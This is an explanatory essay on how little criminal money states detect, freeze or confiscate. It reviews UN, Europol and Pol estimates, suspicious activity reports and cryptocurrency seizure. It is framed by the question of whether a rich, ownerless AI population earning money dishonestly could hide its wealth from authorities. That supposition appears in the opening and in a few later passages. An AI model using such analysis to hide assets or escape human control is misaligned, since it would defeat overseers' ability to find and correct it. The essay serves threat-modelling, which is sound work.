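# How much criminal money escapes detection, and whether a wealthy AI population without an owner could stay hidden

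## How criminal money is counted, noticed and taken

The proceeds of crime are everything that people gain from an offence, whether they spend it, reinvest it in crime, store it or disguise its origin. States try to take these proceeds away, but official estimates suggest that they mostly fail. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking and other transnational organized crimes* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a study for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), put the share of laundered money that authorities seize or freeze at well below one per cent. *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), by the EU's police agency, Europol, found that courts confiscate about one per cent of criminal profits. These percentages suggest that criminal wealth is easy to hide, but investigators have also traced and seized single cryptocurrency fortunes worth billions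 of dollars, so even a very large hoard may be findable.

Suppose copies of AI agents ran, earned money and paid for their own computing power without any human or organisation controlling them. If such an ownerless AI population grew rich, its money would probably pass through the same banks and exchanges as a criminal's money and face the same investigators. A reader might infer from the one per cent that the population would stay hidden, or from the seizures that its wealth would expose it. Both figures describe human criminals, and nobody compiled them to answer this question, so it helps to know what they measure.

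### One sum of money, from the crime to the court

In this example, a fraud ring makes €100 million in a year. The amounts are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic simple, but real criminal money escapes detection or seizure at the same stages.

All €100 million counts as proceeds, but much of it is never laundered, because the ring has to pay callers, buy equipment and cover its members' living expenses. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023), Europol's analysis of financial crime in the EU, describes how some of the proceeds cover past and future running costs, while clean money accumulates with the leaders, who pay members and helpers out of it. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that cocaine wholesalers had about 92% of their gross profits available for laundering in 2009 and retailers only 46%, presumably because street dealers live on much of what they earn. Their estimate for all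 crime was roughly three quarters. This example assumes that the fraud ring launders half, or €50 million.

Money laundering is hiding the origin of criminal proceeds so that their owner can use them as if they were lawful. In the textbook version, criminals bring the money into the financial system, move it around until its source is hard to trace, and then invest it in houses or businesses. Europol's analysts add that criminals can now often skip the first step, because the proceeds of online fraud are in the financial system from the start. According to the same analysis, professional launderers charge 5–20% of the sum. A ring that hired one to launder its €50 million would pay between €2.5 million and €10 million, which would become the launderer's own criminal income.

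Now suppose that banks file suspicious activity reports with the state on €10 million of the laundered money. The other €40 million passes as ordinary business.

A report does not always lead to an investigation. *Anti-Money Laundering*, a review of the US system by Judge and Kashyap, a law professor and an economist, reports that American firms filed 3.6 million reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. Judge and Kashyap could not tell from the data how much of the rise comes from more fraud and better software, and how much from firms filing weak reports to protect themselves. Investigators do use the reports. The criminal branch of the US tax authority reported that, in more than 83% of the cases it recommended for prosecution over three years, the main subject had a related filing from a financial firm. But that percentage covers only cases that had already reached a prosecutor,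 so it doesn't show what happened to the millions of other filings. In the fraud ring's case, suppose investigators pursue €4 million of the €10 million and leave the rest.

They manage to freeze €2 million. Freezing or seizure is provisional and stops a suspect from using an asset while the case runs. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, valued restraint orders, the court orders that do this in criminal cases, at £677.0 million for the year to March 2026, up 37% (*Proceeds of crime denied*). Orders of £1 million or more accounted for £484.0 million of that, so a fairly small number of big cases can change the total substantially. The total had fallen 29% a year earlier, according to *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption.

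Confiscation is the permanent loss of the asset by a final decision, and it typically comes three to six years after the freeze. Europol's 2016 survey suggested that about half of the value frozen is eventually confiscated, so the ring loses €1 million and gets €1 million back. Europol attributed the gap to assets losing value during long proceedings and to the difficulty of proving a criminal origin. It also noted that authorities in some countries return seized money to victims before trial, so that money is never recorded as confiscated. The estimate is rough because 21 national offices supplied figures for seizures and only 15 for confiscations.

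Even a final confiscation order may bring in nothing. Spotlight on Corruption put the unpaid debt on British orders at £2.8 billion, of which officials consider £207 million recoverable. Almost half of the debt is interest on old orders against "hidden assets", meaning property that a court believes a convicted offender has but that nobody has located.

The state may use the money it collects to compensate victims. British law allows this after a conviction, according to the Home Office's *Asset recovery statistical bulletin* (2024). If €400,000 of the ring's last million goes to its victims, they get back less than half a cent for each euro the ring made.

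| Where the €100 million ended up | Amount | What the authorities knew |
|---|---|---|
| Spent or put back into crime | €50m | Nothing |
| Laundered, with no report | €40m | Nothing |
| Reported, then left alone | €6m | A suspicion on file |
| Investigated, but never frozen | €2m | Enough to open a case |
| Frozen, later released | €1m | Enough for a freeze |
| Confiscated | €1m | Enough for a final order |

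The ring kept, spent or lost to its own helpers €99 million, all of which escaped confiscation, but only €90 million escaped notice. Calling the reported €10 million "detected" is a little generous, since a report records a suspicion, while detection means that an authority, a bank or a tracing firm recognises particular money as criminal. Still, detection and confiscation are different, and even careful people confuse them. Judge and Kashyap, for example, give Europol's 1.1% as the share of illegal activity that was "detected", when it is the share confiscated, usually years after somebody had detected the money.

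Real cases also happen in other orders. Police may arrest the ring first and look for the money afterwards, or stop a courier carrying cash that was never deposited in a bank.

### The anti-money-laundering system

The rules behind the reports and freezes come mostly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that governments set up in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. FATF (2012) adopted the current standards, called the Recommendations, in February of that year and last amended them in June 2026. Countries apply them through their own laws, adapted to their legal systems. FATF extended the Recommendations to cryptocurrency in 2018 and revised the parts on recovering assets in 2023. It also assesses how well members and other jurisdictions apply them. FATF (2025) rated more than 80% of jurisdictions low or moderate for effectiveness in asset recovery.

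Private firms do much of the daily work. A bank must establish who its customer is, a duty known as "know your customer". In the United States, a 1970 law only required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold has never changed, so inflation has pushed more and more ordinary payments above it. American banks resisted a general duty to investigate their customers until the attacks of September 2001, after which, Judge and Kashyap write, it passed without real opposition. Even when a bank checks a company's papers, it may learn nothing about the people behind the company. Because more than 80% of the criminal networks active in the EU misuse legal businesses, by Europol's 2023 count, regulators have added duties to identify the "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately controls the company.

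If a payment then doesn't fit what the firm knows about the customer, the firm must send a suspicious activity report and is not allowed to warn the customer. The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, a state office that collects and compares such reports and passes leads to police, prosecutors and tax inspectors. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), set up in 1990. In one exercise after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its analysts went through 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, high officials or people under sanctions.

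The level of scrutiny depends on what kind of firm handles the money. Banks have supervisors who check their controls. American money-transfer and similar businesses are supervised by the tax authority, and Judge and Kashyap consider its oversight far from effective. FinCEN stated in 2013 that existing anti-money-laundering duties covered cryptocurrency businesses, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years afterwards, probably because of a lack of enforcement. A low detection rate in one channel may therefore not hold in another, or in the same channel ten years later.

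Traditionally, a court takes criminal money by convicting a person and ordering them to give up what the crime brought in. Some countries allow extended confiscation, where the court can also take property that it cannot tie to the particular offence. Others let the state take legal action against the property itself without convicting anyone, which is useful when the owner is dead, abroad or unknown. Britain has several of these routes, and the Home Office's *User guide to asset recovery statistics* separates "asset denial" (restraint, seizure, frozen accounts) from "asset recovery" (criminal confiscation, civil forfeiture and civil recovery). National figures do not always cover the same routes, and some of the offices that answered Europol's survey may have counted only criminal proceedings.

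### The interception rate

UNODC's researchers use the term "interception rate" for the share of criminal money that the authorities stop. It is a fraction:

$$\text{interception rate} = \frac{\text{value seized or confiscated}}{\text{estimated value of criminal money}}$$

The words "or" and "criminal money" leave a lot of room. For the fraud ring, with €2 million frozen and €1 million confiscated, the choices give these results:

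| | Divided by all proceeds (€100m) | Divided by laundered proceeds (€50m) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen (€2m) | 2% | 4% |
| Confiscated (€1m) | 1% | 2% |

The four rates range from 1% to 4% for the same criminals and the same police. None of them measures detection, since all four would stay the same if banks reported twice as much and nobody followed it up. If every report counts as a detection, the detection rate would be 10% of all proceeds, or 20% of the laundered part.

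Dividing by all proceeds gives a lower rate than dividing by only the laundered part, because the total is larger. A footnote in Europol's 2016 survey wrongly explains that its percentages are higher than UNODC's because it divided by all proceeds. A likelier reason is that Europol started from a much smaller estimate of criminal income relative to the economy.

Confiscation rates can also mislead because they usually compare money taken in one year with criminal income from another. Suppose courts eventually take 1% of each year's criminal income, but need five years to do it, and that annual criminal income doubles in that time from €50 million to €100 million. The courts then take €0.5 million in the fifth year, which is 0.5% of that year's income, or half the true rate. Dividing by the current year's income understates the rate whenever criminal income is growing.

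Comparing two official totals avoids the guesswork in the denominator, but it does not give a success rate. The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* reports £150.9 million collected on confiscation orders in the year to March 2026, which is 22% of the £677.0 million of restraint orders. The money collected comes largely from older cases, and it can come from offenders whose assets no court ever restrained. The totals also leave out Scotland and are not adjusted for inflation, as the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* notes.

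### Ledgers, keys and exchanges

Cryptocurrency changes what an investigator can see and what an investigator can take, and it changes them by different amounts.

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, usually called a blockchain. Many computers hold copies of it, anyone can read it, and nobody can quietly delete an old entry, though some coins are designed to hide payment details. Only the bank and officials with the right powers can read a bank's records.

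The ledger lists addresses instead of names. An address is a string of characters used to receive and send coins, and one person may have thousands. Blockchain tracing means following payments from address to address and linking some of those addresses to real people or services.

A private key is the secret number that authorises payments from a cryptocurrency address. Anyone who has the key can spend the coins, and without it a court order alone is not enough to move them. Police may therefore know exactly where stolen coins are but be unable to seize them. This is much rarer with bank accounts, because the bank can carry out the order itself.

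An exchange is a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins. Many exchanges hold their customers' keys and must check their identities, so an exchange is where an address is most likely to be linked to a person. Some exchanges neglect these checks or work with criminals. Authorities took down the exchange Bitzlato in January 2023. According to analysis cited by Europol, about 46% of the assets exchanged through Bitzlato, worth around €1 billion, had links to crime.

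A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value follows that of a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issues it and can often freeze the balance at a given address without having the key. *FATF Unveils New Guidelines to Enhance Virtual Asset Recovery*, a trade-press summary of FATF's 2025 guidance by Blockchain.News, lists such freezes among the ways to seize cryptocurrency, along with obtaining the keys and working with exchanges. In 2023, Europol's analysts wrote that criminals were storing value in stablecoins in wallets that law enforcement could not reach. The police cannot open such a wallet, but the issuer can freeze the stablecoins in it if somebody identifies the address and asks in time, and if the issuer is willing to act.

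## The case that almost all criminal money escapes

The best-known estimates put the share of criminal money that states recover between 0.1% and about 2%. These estimates cover criminal money of every kind, from banknotes to houses, and most of the data behind them predate the large cryptocurrency seizures. Some researchers conclude that financial controls barely affect criminals. If they are right, an ownerless AI population that earned money dishonestly would probably lose very little of it to the state.

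All of these estimates divide the money taken from criminals by the money criminals make. There is usually some record of the money taken, even if it is patchy, but nobody records the money made, so most of the work goes into estimating it.

### How the United Nations arrived at $2.1 trillion

Before Pietschmann and Walker published their study, the most quoted figure came from a 1998 speech to FATF by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He said that money laundering probably amounted to 2–5% of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year). He called this a "consensus range" and said that the IMF could not guarantee its accuracy. Nobody published the method behind it. From 1996 to 2000, FATF worked with the main national and international institutions to produce a more scientific estimate, but failed, mainly because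 the data did not exist.

Pietschmann and Walker calculated the world total from earlier estimates. They converted these into shares of GDP so that they could compare different years and countries, and averaged the results.

The oldest estimate behind this case is a FATF calculation for 1988. FATF started from $124 billion of drug sales in the United States and Europe, assumed that traffickers would launder between two thirds and 70% of it, and got about $85 billion. It then assumed that drugs account for a quarter of all laundered money, which gives $340 billion, or 2% of world GDP at the time. Pietschmann and Walker kept both assumptions but started from a UN estimate of worldwide drug sales in 2003, $322 billion. They got $880 billion, or 2.4% of world GDP.

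They also used national estimates from six rich countries, made with very different methods. The Australian estimate multiplies the number of crimes by an average cost per crime. The German one scales up recorded crime on the assumption that the true amount is two to three times higher. That assumption may be cautious, since victim surveys found 2.6 times as many car thefts as the police had recorded and 11 times as many consumer frauds.

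SOS Impresa, an association of businesspeople who resist mafia extortion, had put organised crime's income in Italy at 8.9% of GDP, including €60 billion a year from drugs. Pietschmann and Walker thought the drug figure far too high and used €11.4 billion from Italian drug researchers instead. Their estimate for Italy was still 7.7% of GDP once they included crime outside the mafias. Their estimates for the other five countries, excluding tax evasion, range from 1.2% in Britain, where the estimate covers only some crimes, to 2.3% in the United States. The average for all six countries, weighted by GDP, is 2.5%.

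Poorer countries probably have more criminal income relative to their economies. In Afghanistan, the extreme example, opiate exports in 2006 were worth 46% of GDP. To allow for the difference, Pietschmann and Walker multiplied the rich-country average by 1.4, which gave 3.5% for the world. They derived the factor from estimates by Raymond Baker, founder of the campaign group Global Financial Integrity, that "dirty money" crossing borders was worth 3.6% of GDP worldwide and 2.5% in industrialised countries.

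The average also directly includes Baker's 3.6%, as an estimate of laundered money. That figure covers much more than drug or fraud money, because about two thirds of it comes from commercial dealings such as mispriced trade, mostly done to evade tax.

The last input was a list of estimates, by academics and official bodies, of the worldwide turnover of organised crime. They range from about 1% of GDP to 9.5%, with a mean of 3.6% and a median of 3.3%. The highest is Walker's own, from 1998. Where a source gave only proceeds, Pietschmann and Walker assumed that criminals launder 70% of them, as FATF had done. Their own literature review also gave about 70%, but with a range of 40–80% and based on very few studies.

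| Ingredient | Proceeds, % of world GDP | Laundered, % of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| FATF's method with 2003 drug sales | none | 2.4 |
| Six rich countries, scaled up to the world | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Baker's cross-border dirty money | none | 3.6 |
| Academic and official estimates | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Published average | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The published averages differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded entries. World GDP in 2009 was about $58 trillion, so the averages correspond to $2.1 trillion in proceeds and $1.6 trillion laundered. The ranges, 2.3–5.5% of GDP for proceeds and 2.1–4% for laundering, are roughly what you get by averaging the low ends and the high ends of the underlying estimates separately.

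The groups' shared use of Baker's factor and FATF's 70% helps explain why their estimates agree, which Pietschmann and Walker found surprising. But Pietschmann and Walker also estimated the money from cocaine in much more detail, and the result suggests that the total can't be small. They put retail sales of cocaine in 2009 at $85 billion, of which farmers in the Andes received about $1 billion. They then assumed that traffickers launder only what they earn above ordinary living costs, and used the sizes of individual drug seizures to guess how the trade divides between large and small dealers. This left about $53 billion from cocaine available for laundering that year.

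### The $3.1 billion behind the 0.2%

Pietschmann and Walker took their figures for seized money from the US government. They combined the 2010 and 2011 editions of the State Department's annual report on drug control and money laundering around the world with figures from the two American funds that receive forfeited assets, run by the Justice and Treasury departments. In these data, 38 of the 62 countries examined had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, in 2010 or the latest year available. More than 80% of this was in North America, so the countries elsewhere had together seized less than about $620 million.

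Dividing $3.1 billion by $1.6 trillion gives 0.19%, which Pietschmann and Walker reported as "probably around 0.2%". The more famous "less than 1%" is a looser version of the same result. (In one passage they call the share "detected" and in another "seized", although the data are about seizures.)

The total is incomplete because it covers only 38 of 62 countries, but it is hard to raise the rate much by correcting it. Even if authorities outside North America had seized ten times as much as the data show, the world total would be about $8.7 billion and the rate only 0.5%. And even if the UN had overestimated crime so badly that cocaine was the only crime that made money, the $3.1 billion total would be just 6% of the $53 billion that cocaine traffickers had available to launder.

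Two older calculations for the United States gave similar results. Baker compared about $250 billion of dirty money entering the country each year in the late 1990s with about $250 million captured, or 0.1%. He reported even lower shares for Switzerland and Germany. Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman, who wrote a 2004 book on the fight against money laundering, gave figures for 2001 of $665 million in restitution and fines, against roughly $300 billion laundered in the country. Pietschmann and Walker print the result as 0.4%, but the division gives 0.2%. The calculations count different things, so the exact percentages mean little, but all are below 0.5%.

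Police do much better against the drugs themselves, seizing more than 20% of the opiates produced worldwide and more than 40% of the cocaine. Pietschmann and Walker asked whether launderers could be "really so much smarter than drug traffickers", and concluded that the control system was more likely at fault, because a number of countries were not properly applying the existing treaties and standards. Criminal money is probably also harder to catch because it looks like any other bank balance, whereas cocaine is illegal almost everywhere.

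Some of the money also never reaches a bank that could report it. American drug officials estimated that Mexican and Colombian groups smuggled $18–39 billion in banknotes out of the United States each year. The midpoint is about 45% of what Americans were spending on illegal drugs.

Criminal money that enters the financial system sits among far larger amounts of lawful money. Pietschmann and Walker calculated that $1.5 trillion, an IMF-based estimate of laundering in 2005, was 1.6% of the $94.7 trillion that banks and other wealth managers were looking after. (This compares one year's flow with a stock that built up over decades, so the criminal share of the stock could be higher.) They also argued that people who invest criminal money care more about concealment than about profit. A Dutch study found criminal money mainly in property, normal bank accounts and businesses such as shops, hotels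 and brothels. Investors who accept poor returns to avoid attention are presumably hard to detect.

### Europol's survey of 2010–2014

Europol started from the offices that take the money. Its analysts asked the asset recovery offices of the 28 countries then in the EU what their authorities had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Offices in 25 countries replied, but they kept their records in different ways. Some of the figures were running totals instead of the amount taken in a year, so Europol could not simply add them up. Instead, it worked out a typical rate and applied it to the whole EU:

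1. For each office, the analysts averaged the yearly figures it had supplied.
2. They left out the highest and lowest values and averaged the rest. A typical country froze €96.3 million a year and confiscated €38.8 million.
3. They compared these amounts with the average GDP of the responding countries, which gave 0.018% for freezing and 0.009% for confiscation.
4. They assumed that the same rates held across the EU, which gave €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated a year.
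5. They divided both sums by €110 billion, an estimate of the yearly income from illegal markets in the EU by the Italian research centre Transcrime. The results were 2.2% and 1.1%.

Europol concluded that the other 98.9% of criminal profits "remain at the disposal of criminals". That wording is too strong, because criminals have already spent much of the money, but the calculation suggests that the state takes very little of it.

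Europol excluded the highest values to keep its estimate conservative, and this makes a large difference. In every year of the survey, the largest single return for frozen assets was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, which is more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. The largest return for confiscated assets was between €1.5 billion and €4 billion. Adding these values to the estimate would give about €8.9 billion frozen and €3.4 billion confiscated in an average year, or 8% and 3% of the €110 billion. These figures are generous, since some of the returns may have been running totals. Adding the values triples the confiscation rate, but 97% of the money still escapes confiscation.

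These rates are higher than the UN's 0.2% mostly because the estimate of criminal income is smaller. Transcrime's total equals 0.9% of the EU's GDP, while the UN put laundered money alone at 2.7% of the world's. If laundered money were also 2.7% of GDP in the EU, the €2.4 billion would be about 0.7% of the laundered money. That would still be about three times the UN's world rate, though the data are poor in both cases.

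Europol gives mostly practical reasons for the low rates. Many police forces seemed to have very limited resources for financial investigations, and some recovery offices could not easily consult business registers, bank account records or court decisions. If that is right, much of the money escapes because few people are looking for it, and a government could change this by hiring more investigators.

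### From 1% to "below 2%"

EU officials repeated the 2016 result for several years. In June 2020, the European Commission reported on how countries were applying the EU's 2014 confiscation law. News coverage, including Agence Europe's *Commission reiterates that only 1% of criminal groups' assets are confiscated*, presented the 1% as a figure the Commission was restating, and EU Reporter credited it to Europol. It was probably the 2016 estimate with no new data.

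The underlying figures then changed. *The Other Side of the Coin*, Europol's 2023 analysis of financial crime, gives the yearly profits of nine criminal markets in the EU as €92–188 billion. According to *Economic crime*, a summary by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, authorities confiscate less than 2% of the annual proceeds of organised crime. Officials were still quoting about 2% in 2025. Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority* describes a meeting held after the EU passed a new confiscation directive in 2024. Ministers there were again given a rate of less than 2%, and they agreed that governments should make better use of existing laws.

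The published figures of 1% in 2016 and "below 2%" in 2025 don't establish that the authorities doubled their success. "Below 2%" is only an upper limit, so the 2025 figure could still be 1.1%.

The new range for criminal profits adds to the uncertainty. If authorities were still confiscating €1.2 billion a year, the rate would now be between 0.6% and 1.3%. If they were confiscating 2%, the amount would be between €1.8 billion and €3.8 billion a year. That would be more than before, although inflation and better record-keeping would explain some of the increase. Authorities may well be confiscating more than they did ten years ago, but the jump from 1% to 2% could come entirely from looser rounding and a new estimate of criminal income, so it should not count as evidence of improvement.

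The newest figures count enforcement activity. Eurojust's *Asset recovery, freezing and confiscation* reports that the agency supported 723 cases in 2025 under the regulation that makes EU countries recognise each other's freezing and confiscation orders. EMPACT, the EU's joint programme against organised crime, published its 2025 results for 15 areas of work, including criminal finances and asset recovery. Such results can show that police and prosecutors are busier, but calculating a recovery rate also requires an estimate of what criminals earned in the same year. Criminal income may be rising too. Basel Institute on Governance (2025) highlighted the warning in Europol's 2025 threat assessment that organised crime is evolving "at an unprecedented pace". If criminal income grows as fast as confiscation, the recovery rate will stay the same.

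### Pol's comparison of costs and results

Ronald Pol, who researches anti-money-laundering policy, drew the harshest conclusion from such figures, in work published in 2018 and in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He compared the roughly $3 billion recovered each year with roughly $3 trillion of criminal money, a recovery rate of 0.1%. He also estimated that banks and other regulated firms spend more than $300 billion a year complying with the rules.

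On these figures, firms spend at least $100 for every dollar that the state recovers. Their spending equals about a tenth of all criminal income, and the state recovers about a thousandth of that income. Pol inferred from this that the system has almost no effect on criminal finances. A lawful business would hardly notice losing 0.1% of its revenue to theft. If criminals keep 99.9% of their money, they can pay their members, buy new stock and invest abroad much as they could without the controls. Honest customers face bank charges and delays because of the controls.

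Pol's totals are probably not independent evidence. His $3 billion is very close to the $3.1 billion that Pietschmann and Walker took from American data, and 3.6% of the world economy when he was writing, roughly $85 trillion, is about $3 trillion. His ratio therefore looks like the UN's, but with larger proceeds and with all criminal money counted instead of only the laundered part. He added the cost and the argument about what such a low rate means.

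His conclusion about costs could hold even if his figures contain quite large errors. If compliance really cost $100 billion and the state recovered $10 billion, firms would still be spending $10 for every dollar recovered. But the spending also pays for other things, such as enforcing sanctions and supplying evidence to prosecutors, so recovered money is not the only return on it.

The inference about criminal finances is weaker because confiscation is only one way controls can cost criminals money. Professional launderers could hardly charge as much as they do if anyone could deposit drug money in a bank. Even at the lowest price Europol reports, the fraud ring's launderer would take 2.5% of everything the ring earned, which is 25 times the 0.1% Pol counted. Some people may also decide against a crime because they cannot see how they would use the money, and recovery figures don't include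 them.

Pol's side has a good answer to the point about fees. The launderer is a criminal too, so the fee passes from one offender to another, and none of it goes to the state or the victims. The controls may therefore raise costs for an individual fraudster or drug dealer while hardly reducing the total wealth in criminal hands.

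## The case that the low percentages do not measure detection

A state that takes one euro in a hundred from criminals may have noticed many more, as the fraud ring's case showed. The interception rate is also a poor measure of what the state takes, because estimates of criminal income are hard to check and seizure records have many gaps. It also leaves out the crimes that people decided not to commit. An AI population trying to stay hidden would have more to fear from being noticed than from losing some money, so the low percentages help show whether it could stay hidden only if they are evidence about detection.

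### The estimates of criminal income

The policy analyst Max Singer began his 1971 essay *The vitality of mythical numbers* with the common belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year and committed about half of all property crimes. People first attributed the claim about half the crimes to a police official, then repeated it so often that it became common wisdom. Even the US Attorney General used such estimates.

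Peter Reuter, who later co-wrote the 2004 book on money laundering, took up Singer's phrase in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984). He showed that the usual estimates of how many addicts there were and how many crimes each committed implied more property crime of certain kinds than actually took place. He also found the estimates of total income from drug sales implausible. FATF's first calculation of laundered money, a few years later, started from an estimate of drug sales.

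Reuter explained that such numbers survive partly because governments are under pressure to appear to know more than they do. Many people also have an interest in a high number, almost nobody has an interest in an accurate one, and scholars had paid the subject little attention. He thought the numbers survived mainly because they made no difference to policy, since everyone already agreed that the drug problem was big. Most of this probably applies to money laundering too. It is a reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show how wrong they are.

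At the Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*, a speaker named Thoumi described spending two days at the IMF's headquarters looking for someone who could explain its range of 2–5% of world GDP. He concluded that the range had no real basis. He added that nobody can really estimate world GDP either, and said this made the whole exercise nonsense. This second objection seems too strong, because errors in world GDP must be small next to errors in criminal income. Pietschmann and Walker noted that their own estimate, 2.7%, fell within the IMF's range, but this agreement means little if the range has no real basis.

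Pietschmann and Walker wrote that no method of estimating money laundering counts as a "gold standard" and that biases or missing information weaken all of them. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 2.7–4.4% of world GDP for the proceeds of crime. This interval presumably describes how far the earlier estimates differ from each other, so a mistake shared by those estimates would not widen it.

The result also depends on which criminal money they count. Pietschmann and Walker published several totals for 2009, and each gives a different rate for the same $3.1 billion of seizures:

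| Criminal money counted | Amount in 2009 | Share seized |
|---|---|---|
| All proceeds of crime | $2.1 trillion | 0.15% |
| Laundered money from all crime | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| Laundered money from transnational organised crime | $580 billion | 0.5% |
| Laundered drug money | $230–350 billion | 0.9–1.3% |

The rates in the lower rows are too high, because some of the $3.1 billion probably came from fraud and other crimes that those rows exclude. Counting laundered money from tax and customs evasion would lower the rate. Pietschmann and Walker thought that this could raise the total above 5% of world GDP, which would make the rate about 0.1%.

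The difference between proceeds and laundered money also affects detection. Levi and Reuter point out that offenders often spend their income at once, and only the more disciplined and those with vast profits save it. Nobody can find money that is already spent, so criminals who save are a better comparison for an AI population that tries to grow rich.

Europol admitted a version of this problem. Its analysts did not know what share of criminal income enters the legal economy, and they wrote that this made it hard to tell whether asset recovery works. Citing Reuter, they also called many large estimates of criminal income "mythical numbers", although their own 1.1% figure depends on an estimate of the same kind.

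However, Thoumi also argued that a rough figure is often good enough. If a country's drug revenue is large compared with its legal export earnings, that is useful to know even when estimates vary very widely. The UN's total is useful in the same way, because even the large corrections tried earlier left the rate at 6% or less.

### Adding up what Europol's respondents reported

Europol's survey shows how uncertain the amounts taken are, even though they should be easier to count. The rough correction above added the highest returns to Europol's estimate for the whole EU, which includes guesses for countries that sent no figures. A stricter method is to add up only what the offices reported.

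For 2010, 16 offices gave a figure for frozen assets. Without the highest and the lowest, the other 14 averaged €68.2 million each, which makes about €955 million together. The lowest return adds €1.3 million and the highest adds €9,117 million, for a total of about €10.1 billion. The same steps for each year and for confiscation give this:

| Year | Frozen: largest return | Frozen: all returns | Confiscated: largest return | Confiscated: all returns |
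|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €9.1bn | €10.1bn | €1.6bn | €1.9bn |
| 2011 | €6.9bn | €8.3bn | €1.9bn | €2.4bn |
| 2012 | €4.8bn | €7.0bn | €2.2bn | €2.6bn |
| 2013 | €4.4bn | €6.4bn | €4.0bn | €4.6bn |
| 2014 | €7.4bn | €8.6bn | €1.5bn | €1.7bn |
| Average | €6.5bn | €8.1bn | €2.2bn | €2.6bn |
| Share of €110bn | 5.9% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

On average, one office accounted for about 80% of everything frozen and 85% of everything confiscated. Europol did not name it, and it may not have been the same office each time.

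These totals are also flawed, because some offices reported stocks (everything they were holding) instead of yearly amounts. Suppose the largest returns for frozen assets were all stocks. If those assets stayed frozen for the three to six years that usually pass before confiscation, a stock of €6.5 billion would mean between €1.1 billion and €2.2 billion of new freezes a year. The yearly total for all offices would then be €2.7–3.8 billion, or 2.4–3.4% of criminal income. That is only a little more than Europol's 2.2%, so the size of this correction depends mostly on how one or two offices recorded their frozen assets.

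The largest confiscation figure from any office fell from €4.0 billion in 2013 to €1.5 billion in 2014. A running total can't fall, so these figures are harder to explain as running totals. But 14 offices gave confiscation figures for 2013 and only 10 did for 2014, so perhaps the office with the largest 2013 figure didn't give one for 2014.

Europol also published a higher rate for frozen assets than the 0.018% of GDP it used in its EU estimate. The simple average of the national rates was about 0.05%, nearly three times as high. At that rate, authorities across the EU would be freezing about €6.7 billion a year, or 6% of criminal income. The 0.05% is probably too high, because a simple average gives small countries as much weight as large ones, and some small countries may freeze a lot for their size.

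Other gaps make the official rates too low. Some offices had figures only for certain crimes, such as drug trafficking, or for certain assets, such as bank accounts. The confiscation figures also leave out money that authorities returned to victims before trial. But the authorities must have seized that money first, so the frozen total should already include it. Counting all the returned money as confiscated could not raise the rate for these offices above 7.4%.

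### Reports that banks file

Europol's figures leave out money that banks reported but nobody seized. American firms filed 280,000 suspicious activity reports in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022. Part of the rise comes from new reporting duties on firms other than banks, but banks also file many more reports than they used to.

A rise in this number does not necessarily mean that detection has risen. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda 2018) gives three possible explanations. There may be more laundering to notice. Banks may have become better at noticing it, which could drive launderers to other countries and leave less laundering than before. Or banks may have improved while the amount of laundering stayed the same.

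There is better evidence that investigators use the reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at the six agencies that use FinCEN's database most, asking about 2015 to 2018. Judge and Kashyap report that 72% of respondents had used the data in existing cases. At all six agencies, most respondents had also used the data to start or help with new investigations.

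This survey measures the share of investigators who use reports, but the share of reports that anyone uses is more important. Every investigator could search the database each week without ever opening most of the 3.6 million reports. American law stops agencies from disclosing when and how they use the data, so outsiders can't easily work out the share of reports used. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, came to a similar view about the system worldwide. Governments press firms for more reports, but what happens to them afterwards is far less transparent. In the countries with the most reports, Levi writes, they often lead to few visible prosecutions or recovered assets.

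So a large share of reports probably leads to no publicly visible result, though it's not clear how large. Some of these reports must concern honest customers, whom the authorities were right to leave alone. Others must concern criminals whom nobody had time to investigate. Only the second group involves detected criminal money that the authorities failed to take, and the available figures don't separate the two.

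Even when investigators act, the amount recorded depends a lot on the stage at which it is counted. The criminal branch of the US tax authority reported that, in cases from its last three financial years where the main subject had a related filing, convictions brought $7.7 billion in seizures but only $225 million in forfeitures, the American term for confiscation, plus $256 million in restitution. For the same defendants, an interception rate based on seizures would be about 34 times as high as one based on forfeitures. Part of the difference may come from the usual delay between seizure and forfeiture.

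The amount of money that governments seize or freeze also depends on what the law allows. By March 2023, a task force that included the United States and the EU had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to Russians under sanctions, almost 19 times the $3.1 billion that Pietschmann and Walker found for an entire year of money-laundering seizures. Governments had to prove only that the money belonged to someone on a list, not that it came from crime. Banks could find large sums quickly because they knew whose money to look for. Noticing an owner whom nobody has named is much harder, so the $58 billion is weak evidence of how well banks would do that.

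### The FinCEN Files

In 2020, journalists obtained the FinCEN Files, more than 2,500 documents from FinCEN that were mostly suspicious activity reports. The public rarely sees such reports because American law keeps them confidential.

In the leaked reports, banks told the state about payments they had carried out. An American bank can usually report a payment and still process it. When it does, the customer keeps the money, even though both the bank and the state have reason to suspect it.

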